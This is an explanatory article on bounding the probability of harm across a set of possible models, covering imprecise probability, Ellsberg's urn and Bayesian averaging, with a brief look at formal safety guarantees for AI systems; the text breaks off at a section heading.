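# Safety bounds over a set of models: limiting the probability of harm when the right model is unknown

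## What does it mean to bound harm over a set of models?

A safety bound over a set of models is a limit on the probability of harm that holds under every model in a stated set. Safety claims usually cover only one model. An engineer builds a mathematical model of a machine and its surroundings, calculates that an accident has a probability of one in a million per year, and compares this with what the regulator tolerates. If the model is wrong, the conclusion can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct. To bound harm over a set, the engineer instead specifies the range of models that the evidence leaves open, and accepts the machine only if the probability of harm stays under the limit in every one of them.

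Here, a *model* is a mathematical description that gives each event, including harm, a probability for each way of acting. (It does not mean an AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot.) A *policy* is the rule by which the machine, or the person running it, chooses actions. It can be as simple as "operate 100 times, then stop". The *harm event* is the outcome whose probability somebody wants to limit. It must be defined precisely enough that people can agree afterwards on whether it happened, so "at least one patient receives an overdose this year" is suitable but "the machine turns out to be unsafe" is not. The *safety limit*, written p, is the largest probability of the harm event that the people responsible will accept, which they must decide rather than calculate.

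With these terms, the usual claim and the stronger one look like this:

> P(harm) is at most p under model m.

> The supremum of P(harm) over all m in the set is at most p.

The supremum of a collection of numbers is the smallest number that none of them exceeds. For a finite set of models, it is the largest probability of harm under any of them. For an infinite set there may be no largest probability, because the probabilities may approach a value that no model reaches. A *worst-case bound* is either this supremum or a number proved to be at least as large. A looser bound that is still within the limit is enough to show that a machine meets it, and is often much easier to prove.

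The operator chooses one policy without knowing which model is right, and that policy has to keep the probability of harm under the limit in every model. It is not enough for each model to have some safe policy if no single policy is safe in all of them.

### One hundred operations

Suppose that a machine performs 100 operations, each of which causes harm with probability q, independently of the others. The value of q is unknown. The harm event is that at least one operation causes harm. The probability that no operation causes harm is (1 − q)^100, so the probability of the harm event is 1 − (1 − q)^100. Suppose also that the evidence rules out all but three values of q, and that the safety limit is 25%.

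| What the analyst uses | Probability of at least one harm | Within the 25% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.001 | 9.5% | yes |
| q = 0.002 | 18.1% | yes |
| q = 0.004 | 33.0% | no |
| Equal-weight average of the three | 20.2% | yes |
| Worst-case bound over the three | 33.0% | no |

An analyst who takes the middle value as the best estimate reports an 18.1% probability of harm and approves the machine. A colleague who weights the three models equally reports 20.2% and also approves it. The machine fails under the set-wide claim, because the probability is 33.0% under one of the models that the evidence has not excluded.

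That failure means nobody can yet claim, on this evidence, that the probability of harm is under 25%. It does not show that the machine is dangerous, because the value 0.004 may well be false. The operator can either change the policy or learn more. If the machine stops after 71 operations, the worst-case bound drops to 24.8% and the machine passes under all three models (a 72nd operation would raise the bound to 25.1%). For the full run of 100 operations, the 25% limit corresponds to a q of about 0.0029, so evidence that rules out every higher value would let the full run go ahead.

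### Chance and ignorance

The operator cannot know whether harm will occur, for two reasons. The first is chance, which each model describes. Even if the manufacturer revealed that q is exactly 0.002, there would still be an 18.1% probability of harm in the next 100 operations. The second is ignorance about which model is right, that is, whether q is 0.001, 0.002 or 0.004. Testing can reduce this ignorance. In 10,000 trial operations, one would expect about 10, 20 or 40 harms depending on q, so the count would probably show which value is right, but if that value were 0.002, the probability of harm in the next 100 operations would still be 18.1%.

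An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), which takes this example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, calls a prospect "risky" if its outcomes have known probabilities and "ambiguous" if those probabilities are unknown or only partly known. A bet on red is risky because its probability of winning is known to be one third, while a bet on blue is ambiguous because its probability could be anything from zero to two thirds.

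The urn has a correct probability, which someone could find by tipping out the marbles and counting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the statistician Peter Walley separated cases like this, where a correct probability exists but is unknown, from cases of indeterminacy, where it is doubtful that a single correct probability exists. The failure rate of a mass-produced valve looks like the first kind of case, while the probability that a rival firm will try to sabotage the machine next year may be the second. The worst-case calculation is the same for both. The set of models for the valve can be wrong because it leaves out the true failure rate. Sabotage may have no true probability to leave out, in which case the mistake would be to draw the set more narrowly than the evidence allows.

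### Lower and upper probability

In imprecise probability, the field that works with sets of probability distributions, an event's *lower* and *upper probability* are the smallest and largest probabilities that the set gives it (strictly, the infimum and supremum). For the 100 operations, the lower probability of harm is 9.5% and the upper probability is 33.0%. The set-wide safety claim is therefore that the upper probability of harm is at most p. An event's upper probability is always one minus the lower probability of its opposite, so an upper probability of 33.0% for harm is equivalent to a lower probability of 67.0% for a run without harm.

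Such a set is usually called a *credal set*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one way to picture it, as a committee in which each probability function represents one member's opinions and the whole committee represents one person's state of belief. Authors commonly also require a credal set to be closed, meaning that it contains its own limit points, and convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two distributions in it.

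The three models in the example do not form a convex set, but adding all their weighted averages does not change the worst-case bound. If P and Q are two distributions and λ is a weight between 0 and 1, their average gives harm the probability λP(harm) + (1 − λ)Q(harm), which cannot exceed the larger of P(harm) and Q(harm). So the supremum stays at 33.0%. The enlarged set includes the equal-weight average, which gives harm a probability of 20.2%, and the average under any other weights, so the worst-case bound holds for all of them.

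A pair of lower and upper probabilities carries less information than the set behind it. In the urn, blue and yellow each have an upper probability of two thirds. These add up to four thirds, but every distribution in the set gives "blue or yellow" a probability of exactly two thirds, because 60 of the 90 marbles are one or the other. So if several things count as harm, the analyst should define one harm event that includes them all and find its upper probability. Adding the upper probabilities of the separate harms is still safe, since the sum is never too low, but the analyst may then reject machines that meet the limit.

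### What the bound depends on

The set-wide claim is guaranteed only if the true model is in the set, a condition called *coverage*. If q is really 0.006, the probability of harm over 100 operations is 45.2%, so the worst-case bound of 33.0% is false even if it was calculated correctly.

Coverage can fail for less obvious reasons than a wrong range for q, such as an assumption shared by every model in the set. All three models in the example treat the operations as independent. Suppose q is still at most 0.004 for each operation, but the operations may not be independent. Then the probability of at least one harm can be as high as 100 × 0.004, or 40%. This happens if q is 0.004 for every operation and no two operations ever both cause harm. Varying q over a wide range would not cover this case if every model in the set still treated the operations as independent.

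Even with coverage, the bound limits the probability of harm but does not rule harm out. The shortened run of 71 operations passes, but if q is 0.004, about one such run in four will cause harm, which is consistent with the bound. An operator who runs a thousand of these machines can expect up to about 250 harmful runs. If that is intolerable, the operator needs a lower limit or a harm event defined for the whole fleet.

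### Knight, Levi and Walley

Frank Knight introduced the distinction between chance and ignorance into economics in 1921 with *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, which set out to explain why firms make profits when perfect competition should drive profit to zero. Knight argued that risk, in the sense of "a known chance", does not stop competition from eliminating profit, because firms can still plan. He thought only unmeasurable uncertainty could explain profit, and he reserved the word "uncertainty" for it. Later writers use the term *Knightian uncertainty* for situations where no single probability distribution is justified.
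Knight did not use sets of distributions to represent this uncertainty, but others later did.

The philosopher Isaac Levi became a leading defender of representing belief by a set of probability functions, in *On indeterminate probabilities* (1974) and several later books. He insisted that using a set need not be a sign of confused thinking. In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (1985), he complained that Bayesians, who represent belief by a single probability function, often confuse a badly measured definite probability with a considered refusal to name one. A person may see clearly that the evidence supports no one number, and that picking one would be, in Levi's words, "unwarranted and arbitrary".

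Convexity was also part of Levi's theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he held that someone torn between two probability functions should not rule out any possible resolution of the conflict, and he counted all their weighted averages as possible resolutions. The argument has a gap, since certain events may be independent under both functions but not under their average. In the machine example, the operations are independent within each of the three models, but under the average, harm in the first operation makes the highest q more likely and so makes harm in the second more likely too. This does not affect a bound on one event's probability, as the calculation above showed.

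Levi also distinguished the set from what he called the corpus of knowledge, the statements that a person takes for certain while forming probabilities. Engineers who calculate the load on a bridge, for example, take basic physics for granted. In the 100-operation example, the corpus includes the assumptions that the operations are independent and that q is the same for each one. Coverage therefore depends on the corpus as much as on the list of values for q.

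Walley developed much of the subject's mathematics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* with popularizing the term "imprecise probability". By then there were alternatives to sets of distributions, including belief functions and possibility measures, which are special kinds of upper and lower probability. *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Walley, 1999) gives examples of common types of uncertainty that these cannot represent. Walley wrote that sets of probability measures are considerably more general, but that they too may carry too little information for some purposes.

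### A formal definition for AI systems

In AI safety, the idea appears in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper proposing that developers equip AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Definition A.1 in the appendix (B.1 in a later version) states what such a guarantee consists of. S is the set of possible world states, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. Δ(X) is the set of probability distributions over X, 𝒫(X) is the set of subsets of X, and an asterisk denotes finite sequences. Π is the set of all policies and M, in this definition, is the set of all world models.

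| Object | Definition | In the 100-operation example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy π | (O × A)* × O → Δ(A): from the history so far to a distribution over actions | operate 100 times, then stop |
| World model m | S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S)): from a state and an action to a *set* of distributions over the next observation and state | for "operate": harm with probability 0.001, 0.002 or 0.004 |
| Safety specification ψ | Π × M → [0, 1]: one number for each policy and world model | the largest probability of at least one harm |
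| Verifier V | Π × M → 𝒫([0, 1]): an algorithm that computes or estimates ψ | the formula 1 − (1 − q)^100 at the highest q, giving 33.0% |

The system qualifies if the verifier's output lies in a permissible set, which in this example is the range from 0 to 25%. The machine again fails to qualify.

The 𝒫 in the second row means that a world model can return a set of distributions for each state and action. According to a footnote to the definition, it may also return a single distribution, as an ordinary probabilistic model does, as a special case, or it may return a credal set. What Dalrymple and colleagues call one world model is therefore a set of models in the terms used above, because picking one distribution from the set at every step yields a single ordinary model. The picks may differ from step to step, so q could be 0.001 for one operation and 0.004 for the next. In the example,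 the bound is still 33.0%, because the worst sequence has q = 0.004 every time. In systems whose later steps depend on earlier ones, varying the picks can change the bound a great deal.

Definition A.1 allows the specification ψ to be any function with values between 0 and 1, so an analyst could choose one that averages over the set of models rather than taking the worst case. Harm has to stay under the limit in every model only if the analyst writes the supremum into ψ. Dalrymple and colleagues do require this when they discuss human beings, whose behaviour they think is too complex for a model that is both accurate and open to inspection. In that case, the world model may list a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier has to check the specification against each of them. Their informal definition is more permissive and accepts a guarantee relative to a single world model,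 a set of them or a distribution over them. Any of these is hard to build for real surroundings. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that verifiable models of how AI systems affect their environment "remain challenging to construct".

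## Why can a single model claim more than anyone knows?

A single probability distribution must assign a probability to every event it covers, even when nobody has evidence for that probability. Someone who sees only the final figure cannot tell which parts came from data and which the modeller supplied to complete the calculation. Several arguments for using a set of models start from this problem, but they prove different things, and one of them is also an objection to sets. A safety case with one model also takes less work than one with a set and gives a simpler answer.

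### Thirty red balls

The urn from the previous section shows the problem in its simplest form. In Ellsberg's version, from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the 60 balls that are not red are black or yellow. The evidence is consistent with every distribution (1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ) for red, black and yellow, with λ anywhere from 0 to 2/3.

A person who has to name one number for black will probably say 1/3, since nothing favours black over yellow. Red and black then have the same probability. Suppose one colour causes harm and the safety limit is 40%. If the harmful colour is red, the urn meets the limit whatever the mix of black and yellow. If it is black, the single model still gives 1/3 and the urn passes, but the urn may hold 60 black balls, which would make the probability of harm 2/3. A safety engineer needs to distinguish these two situations, but the single model gives 1/3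 in both.

Ellsberg was mainly interested in how people bet. He questioned a theory, associated with Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, that infers people's probabilities from their choices. Under this theory, if you would rather bet on red than on black, you consider red more probable. Ellsberg asked people to choose between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
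|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. Each time, they pick the bet whose probability of winning they know (1/3 for I and 2/3 for IV). No single distribution fits both choices, because preferring I to II requires P(red) > P(black), while preferring IV to III requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and so P(black) > P(red). The choices also violate Savage's "sure-thing principle", by which an outcome that pays the same under both bets should not affect the choice between them. Yellow pays nothing under both I and II and $100 under both III and IV, and the two pairs are otherwise identical.

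Ellsberg did not run a controlled experiment. He reported that some people, including Savage himself, kept to their choices after thinking the conflict through, while others, such as the economist Paul Samuelson, followed the axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many later experimental subjects showed the same pattern of choices, though some experiments suggest that it is rarer than usually thought. The encyclopedia also cites Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein (2009), who explain the pattern without using a set of models: people may suspect that whoever offers a bet can manipulate the odds. The betting behaviour therefore does not settle how a rational person should represent the urn. The safety argument does not depend on how people bet, because the range from 0 to 2/3 follows from what they know about the urn's contents.

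Ellsberg accepted that a person could weigh the possible distributions and combine them into one number. But he argued that the person could still ask how much the information behind that number was worth, which the number itself did not measure. He called this further quality of the information "ambiguity". Defenders of a single prior reply that the combined number is all a decision needs.

### Even weights depend on the description

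The figure of 1/3 for black came from treating black and yellow alike. This follows the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. The result depends on how someone lists the possibilities. If the list for a new machine is "harm this year" and "no harm this year", the principle gives harm a probability of 1/2. If someone splits harm into "harm from an electrical fault" and "harm from any other cause", the probability of harm rises to 2/3, although nobody has learned anything about the machine.

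The same thing happens with continuous quantities. Suppose a valve fails at a constant but unknown rate, and two engineers know only that its mean time to failure, T, is between 1 and 10 years. The failure rate, 1/T, is therefore between 0.1 and 1 per year, and the probability of failure within the first year is 1 − e^(−1/T). One engineer spreads probability evenly over T, and the other spreads it evenly over the rate. The safety limit is again 25%.

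| What the engineer assumes | Probability that T is under 2 years | Probability of failure within a year | Within the 25% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T is uniform between 1 and 10 years | 11.1% | 21.4% | yes |
| Rate is uniform between 0.1 and 1 per year | 55.6% | 40.3% | no |
| Nothing beyond the range (worst case) | up to 100% | 63.2% | no |

Both engineers would say they had assumed nothing beyond the range. However, rates between 0.5 and 1 per year take up five ninths of the range of rates, while the corresponding times, between 1 and 2 years, take up only one ninth of the range of times. But the worst-case bound is 63.2% either way, because "T between 1 and 10 years" and "a rate between 0.1 and 1 per year" describe the same set of models.

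The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a general version of this argument from Jake Chandler (2014). Someone who suspends judgement about a quantity X should treat intervals of equal size alike, and should also suspend judgement about 1/X, which is essentially the same quantity in another form. No single distribution can meet both requirements, but the set of all distributions over X does. The encyclopedia's real example, from climate modelling, is how long ice stays in a cloud and how fast it falls out.

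This is an argument against choosing a distribution for its evenness. It doesn't apply to an engineer who takes the distribution from failure records for similar valves. Jon Williamson, who defends a method of choosing the most even distribution, argues that the choice of language already encodes some of the evidence. That is plausible for a valve, since engineers may have good reasons to think in terms of rates. It is harder to believe in an example from Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and we have to judge how probable it is that the next object is toothpaste. There is no obvious list of possibilities to spread the probability over.

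### Possibilities without a measure

The two valve engineers could at least each write down a uniform distribution, but this is not always possible. Dalrymple (2024) writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis behind a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), that some spaces of possibilities do not come with a probability measure, or even with a canonical base measure. The point appears under "Epistemic conservatism" in an appendix of draft research questions. A base measure gives the size of a region of possibilities before anyone assigns probabilities, as length does on a line. Without an agreed measure of size, "spread the probability evenly" has no definite meaning.

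For the valve, there were two natural measures of size, and they disagreed. It is hard to name even one natural measure for the set of all computer programs that an intruder might write. A uniform distribution can be impossible even when the possibilities are easy to list. For example, the number of attempts that the intruder will make may have no upper limit. If every whole number had the same positive probability, the probabilities would add up to infinity, and if every number had probability zero, they would add up to zero. Every distribution over the whole numbers therefore favours some numbers over others, and the analyst may have no evidence about which to favour.

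Dalrymple concludes that a modelling language for safety has to include both ordinary probability and nondeterminism, meaning choices left open without probabilities. He suggests representing both with closed convex sets of distributions, each with a total probability that may be less than 1, which also allows for a process that never finishes. His one-paragraph argument shows that a uniform prior cannot be a general way to express ignorance, but it leaves open that an analyst could have good reasons for some other prior.

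In LessWrong comments posted as davidad, Dalrymple goes further and argues that no single distribution leads to the right bet against an adversary who can predict your choice. In his example, you can bet on heads, on tails, or on a roll of a twenty-sided die, and the die bet is worth 0.45 of the prize on average. The adversary sets the coin to land heads exactly when you bet on tails. Any single distribution for the coin gives one side a probability of at least 1/2, so you would choose that side over the die and lose every time. If you instead allow every probability of heads from 0 to 1, the minimum probability of each side is zero, and the die is the best bet in the worst case.

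The same mistake is possible in security planning. Suppose a building has two doors and one guard, and the planner gives each door a fixed probability of being the intruder's target. After placing the guard at the likelier door, the planner calculates that the probability of a break-in is at most 1/2. But an intruder who watches the guard and chooses the other door gets in every time. A single model could avoid this mistake by using a different probability of attack on each door for each placement of the guard. The planner would then need to know how the intruder responds to the guard, and would have to guess if the evidence did not cover that.

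### When the safety argument may be wrong

So far, the modeller has lacked evidence for some number inside the model. A calculation may also be wrong altogether. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They argue that this figure is really a conditional probability, because it assumes that the report's own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the statement that the argument is sound, then:

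> P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. Ord and colleagues illustrate the formula by also assuming a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which brings the total to just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Often, though, nobody has any idea what P(X | not A) is. If it can be as high as 1, the total can be as high as about one in a thousand, and nobody can claim a tighter limit. Making the report's figure smaller would hardly change this limit.

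To gauge how often such arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do. They take this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted, though they allow that the hard sciences may do better. They distinguish three kinds of flaw: an inadequate background theory, an inadequate model built from that theory, and a mistake in the calculation. A mistake of the third kind lost NASA a Mars probe in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units where another required metric ones.

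The chance that an analysis is unsound matters mainly when the probability it reports is tiny. The worst-case bound for the 100-operation machine was 33.0%, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that the whole analysis is unsound raises it to 33.1% at most. For the catastrophe, the same chance raises the bound a millionfold. A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than reported, but Ord and colleagues argue that when the reported figure is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher.

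They test the idea on particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven in the United States, some people worried that it might produce "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. An influential analysis put the probability of such a disaster below two in a billion per year of operation. Its evidence was that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in space without visible disaster. But the argument needed about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the reported bound.

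Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the RHIC argument in 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years. The Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be left to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected analysis gave a risk below one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original bound. The flaw left the original bound unjustified but did not show that the collider was dangerous.

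For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, Ord and colleagues started from a tolerable level of risk. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths out of 6.5 billion people at risk, then P(X | not A) P(not A) must be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a flaw were one in ten thousand, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought assuming this without a substantive argument was overly bold, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word. But they praised an analysis by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano for combining three separate arguments about black holes, so that a later argument could still hold if an earlier one failed. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano later spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of a flaw is 10^31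 times larger than that.

The formula follows from the axioms of probability, so people who always use a single distribution must also accept it. They can fill in every term with a best guess, as in the one-in-a-million illustration. The argument for using a set of distributions instead rests on P(X | not A), because a guess for that term has the least support.

### No more precise than the evidence

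Some philosophers hold that beliefs should be no more precise than the evidence for them. James Joyce argues for this by distinguishing the balance of evidence from its weight, which is roughly how much of it there is. If you know that one coin is fair and know nothing about another, the evidence is evenly balanced for both, so a single probability of heads would be 0.5 in each case. With a set of probabilities, the fair coin gets exactly 0.5 and the unknown coin gets the whole range from 0 to 1. Walley gave a similar reason for using sets, writing that when there is little information, no amount of clever reasoning can be expected to reveal a most probable hypothesis.

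The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a measure, taken from Franz Huber, of how much the evidence leaves open about an event's probability. The measure is 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities of the event and its opposite. For black in the urn, the lower probabilities are 0 and 1/3, so the measure is 2/3. For red, they are 1/3 and 2/3, so it is 0. With a single distribution the measure is always 0, so anyone who uses one is committed to saying that the evidence settles the probability of every event.

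A wide range of harm probabilities can result from conflicting evidence as well as from too little evidence. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, the range of probabilities for heads may be wide even though there is plenty of testimony. An operator therefore cannot tell from the range alone whether to collect more data or find out why the existing data conflict.

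Miriam Schoenfield (2012) disputes the principle, arguing that evidence always supports a precise degree of belief and that people may be imprecise only because their ability to compute is limited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that complexity explains some imprecision but not all of it, and that the case for sets needs only some evidence to warrant imprecise belief. That seems right, and the urn is a good example of such evidence. But the principle is about what to believe, and it doesn't provide a safety rule. Someone could accept that the probability of harm lies between 9.5% and 33.0% and still ask why the decision should depend on the 33.0%. The reason has to come from the stakes and from what the people at risk are owed.

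### Where to draw the edges

The modeller still has to decide which models belong in the set, and its boundaries can depend on how the models are described, just as the uniform prior did. Suppose the best estimate of the valve's mean time to failure is 2 years, and the engineer allows for an error of 50% either way. Applying that margin to the time gives a range of 1 to 3 years and a worst-case probability of failure within a year of 63.2%. Applying it to the rate gives a range of 0.25 to 0.75 per year and a worst case of 52.8%.

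A narrow set of models can look cautious without being so. If an analyst replaces q = 0.001 in the 100-operation machine with every value from 0.0009 to 0.0011, the bound rises only from 9.5% to 10.4%. The wider range helps little if the evidence also allows 0.004. Experts have published ranges that were far too narrow. Ord and colleagues describe the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, whose designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15 because their model neglected the reactions of lithium-7. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The actual age is about 4.5 billion years, and adjusting the quantities in his model would not have revealed the missing source of heat.

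Making the set as wide as possible causes a different problem. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* sets out an objection from Roger White and Aron Vallinder, which they call "inertia": people who begin with a very wide set of priors can keep the same range of probabilities however much they learn. Suppose that the set includes priors about whether a machine causes harm that respond to evidence at every rate, however slow. One of them might be equivalent to having already seen a million operations that ended in harm and one that did not. After 10,000 real operations without harm, that prior still gives harm in the next operation a probability of about 99%. Others respond even more slowly, so the upper probability never falls below 1. The analyst can exclude such priors, or discard those that predicted the data badly, but then has to decide how slow or how bad is too much. If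 the evidence does not settle that, the principle that beliefs should reflect only the evidence is again in doubt.

The formula for flawed arguments applies to sets too. Ord and colleagues warn that conservative estimates from the most extreme values or assumptions that fit the data are not enough, because the theory, the model or the calculation may still be wrong. Let A now be the statement that the true model is in the set and the worst-case calculation is correct. If the bound is one in a billion and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that A is false, the known limit on the probability of harm is still about one in a thousand, as it was for the single model. A set improves on a single model here only to the extent that it makes A more likely. Dalrymple accepts that people have to vouch for A. His programme requires teams of humans to audit the mathematical models that bound what might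 occur, so the models have to be in a language that humans can understand.

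## Why not put a prior on the models and average?

The usual Bayesian alternative is to give each model a prior weight, update the weights as data come in, and average the probability of harm over the models. This turns the set into a single distribution. It also answers two serious complaints about worst-case bounds, that they make poor use of evidence and that one far-fetched model can determine the bound.

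For the 100-operation machine, equal weights on the three values of q gave an average of 20.2%, against a worst case of 33.0%. Suppose the operator runs 1,000 trial operations and none of them causes harm. The probability of this result is 36.8% if q is 0.001, 13.5% if q is 0.002 and 1.8% if q is 0.004. Bayes's rule multiplies each model's weight by the corresponding probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The weight on 0.004 falls from 33.3% to 3.5%, and the average falls to 12.6%. The worst-case bound stays at 33.0% unless somebody removes 0.004 from the set.

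Suppose that, before the trial, a reviewer has heard a rumour about a bad batch of parts and proposes a fourth model, in which q is 0.05. If the analyst gives it a weight of one in a thousand, the average rises from 20.2% to 20.3%. The worst-case bound rises from 33.0% to 99.4%. Someone who applies that bound to this machine acts exactly as if they were certain that q is 0.05, although nobody believes it.

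Not running the machine may also cause harm, for instance if patients would go untreated without it. A Bayesian can average over the models to compare the expected harm from running it with the expected harm from not running it.

### A thousand copies

Averaging needs more care when many machines share the same unknown. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a machine for 100 operations each, and every copy has the same q because they all came from one production line. With equal weights, the averaged probability of harm is 20.2% for each copy. An analyst who treats the copies as independent will badly misjudge the fleet's risk.

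| | Each copy has an independent 20.2% probability of harm | All copies share one unknown q |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of copies that cause harm | 202 | 202 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 13 | 98 |
| Probability that more than 250 cause harm | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 3 |

If all the copies share the same q, the number of harmful copies will be close to 95, 181 or 330, depending on the value of q. It will almost certainly exceed 250 if q is 0.004, and almost certainly not otherwise.

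Let R be the probability that one copy causes harm, which depends on q, and let n be the number of copies. The variance of the number of harmful copies is then:

> n × E[R(1 − R)] + n² × Var(R)

The first term comes from chance and the second from ignorance about q. For 1,000 copies, they are about 152 and 9,422. Doubling the fleet doubles the first term but quadruples the second, so in a large fleet chance largely averages out and the shared error remains.

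A careful Bayesian avoids this mistake by using a hierarchical model, with one distribution for q and another for harm given q, which produces the right-hand column of the table. The mistake was to average over the models for one copy and then multiply as if the copies were independent. The copies are independent within each model but not under the average, and the same is true of the operations of a single machine.

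Sharing q also leaves the expected number of harmful copies at 202. Sharing q matters only if 330 harms at once are more than proportionally worse than 95, perhaps because hospitals could not cope. A Bayesian can include that extra harm in the utilities.

### What the prior still has to supply

The remaining disagreement is about the "1 in 3", which is the prior weight on q = 0.004. An analyst who had given that value a weight of 10% would report a 10% probability that more than 250 copies cause harm. Chance accounts for much of the answer for a single machine, but the answer for a large fleet depends almost entirely on the weight the analyst chose.

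If that weight comes from factory records showing that a third of production lines have q = 0.004, the Bayesian has the better argument, because ignoring the records would waste evidence. If there are no records, the weight reflects only the analyst's choice of prior. The trial data lower the weight in either case, but how far depends on where it started.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Bayesians can answer the objection that a single probability doesn't show how little evidence supports it. They can point to resiliency, which is how little a probability would change in response to new data. An analyst who knows that a copy's probability of harm is 20.2% will not revise it after one harmless run, while an analyst who averaged over three values to get the same figure will. The full distribution therefore contains this information, but ordinary expected utility treats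 the two 20.2% figures alike in a single decision about one machine. A theory that favoured the more resilient figure would depart from orthodox Bayesianism as much as sets do.

A set also helps when several parties must accept the same claim. The operator, the regulator and the patients may give the three models different weights and so calculate different averages. The worst-case bound is at least as high as all of these averages, so the parties need to agree only on the list of models. Compromise weights would not fully resolve the disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1989 result by Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish about groups whose members differ in both their probabilities and their utilities. Unless such a group adopts one member's own probabilities and utilities, no precise compromise can be sure to respect every preference that all the members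 share.

### Elga's two bets

Some philosophers object that nobody can act sensibly on a set of probabilities. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines that someone offers you two bets in quick succession on a proposition H, such as rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. You know about both bets in advance, you care only about money, and you learn nothing about H between the offers. Taking both bets earns $5 whether or not H is true, so it would be foolish to refuse both.

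If your probability for H is p, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p dollars, and bet B of 25p − 10. Refusing A makes sense only if p is at least 60%, and refusing B only if p is at most 40%, so nobody with a single probability has reason to refuse both. But suppose your probabilities for H range from 10% to 80%. Then the expected value of bet A ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to $10. Many rules for choosing with imprecise beliefs, including Levi's and Walley's, can permit you to refuse each bet when it is offered, so you may end up with nothing.

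Elga considers several ways to forbid this and rejects them all. You could bet as if your probability were 45%, the midpoint of the range. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then have to be worth exactly $45 to you, and if the evidence can support such a precise price, it is hard to see why it could not support a precise probability. You could narrow your range to fit what you have just done, but then putting on a rain poncho would make you confident of rain. Or you could refuse A and plan to accept B. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. When she considers B, its consequences are the same whether or not she refused A, so that refusal should not affect her choice.

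Elga later withdrew part of the argument. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that one well-known rule escapes it. This is *maxmin expected utility*, also called maximin, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989. It judges each option by its lowest expected utility over the set:

> Choose the option a that maximizes the minimum of E_P[u(a)] over all P in the set.

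Suppose you follow this rule and look ahead. If you accept A, you will also accept B, because the pair earns $5 for certain while A alone may be worth −$5. If you refuse A, you will also refuse B, because B alone may be worth −$7.50. You are therefore choosing between $5 and nothing, so you accept A. Without looking ahead, you would judge A on its own and refuse it, then do the same with B.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue more broadly that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable sequences of choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they accept rules that merely permit refusing both bets. The encyclopedia adds that a lack of good decision rules would not show that sets misdescribe belief.

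That seems right about belief, but it doesn't much help a regulator who must say yes or no. Suppose a hospital is considering two backup generators, one that fails in hot weather and one that fails in cold weather, and nobody can say how probable either is. Each generator alone has a high upper probability of leaving the hospital without power. Together they keep the power on in every model. A regulator who tests the generators one at a time will reject both, which is the same mistake as refusing both bets. The regulator can avoid it by testing the complete policy, "install both".

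### When learning widens the range

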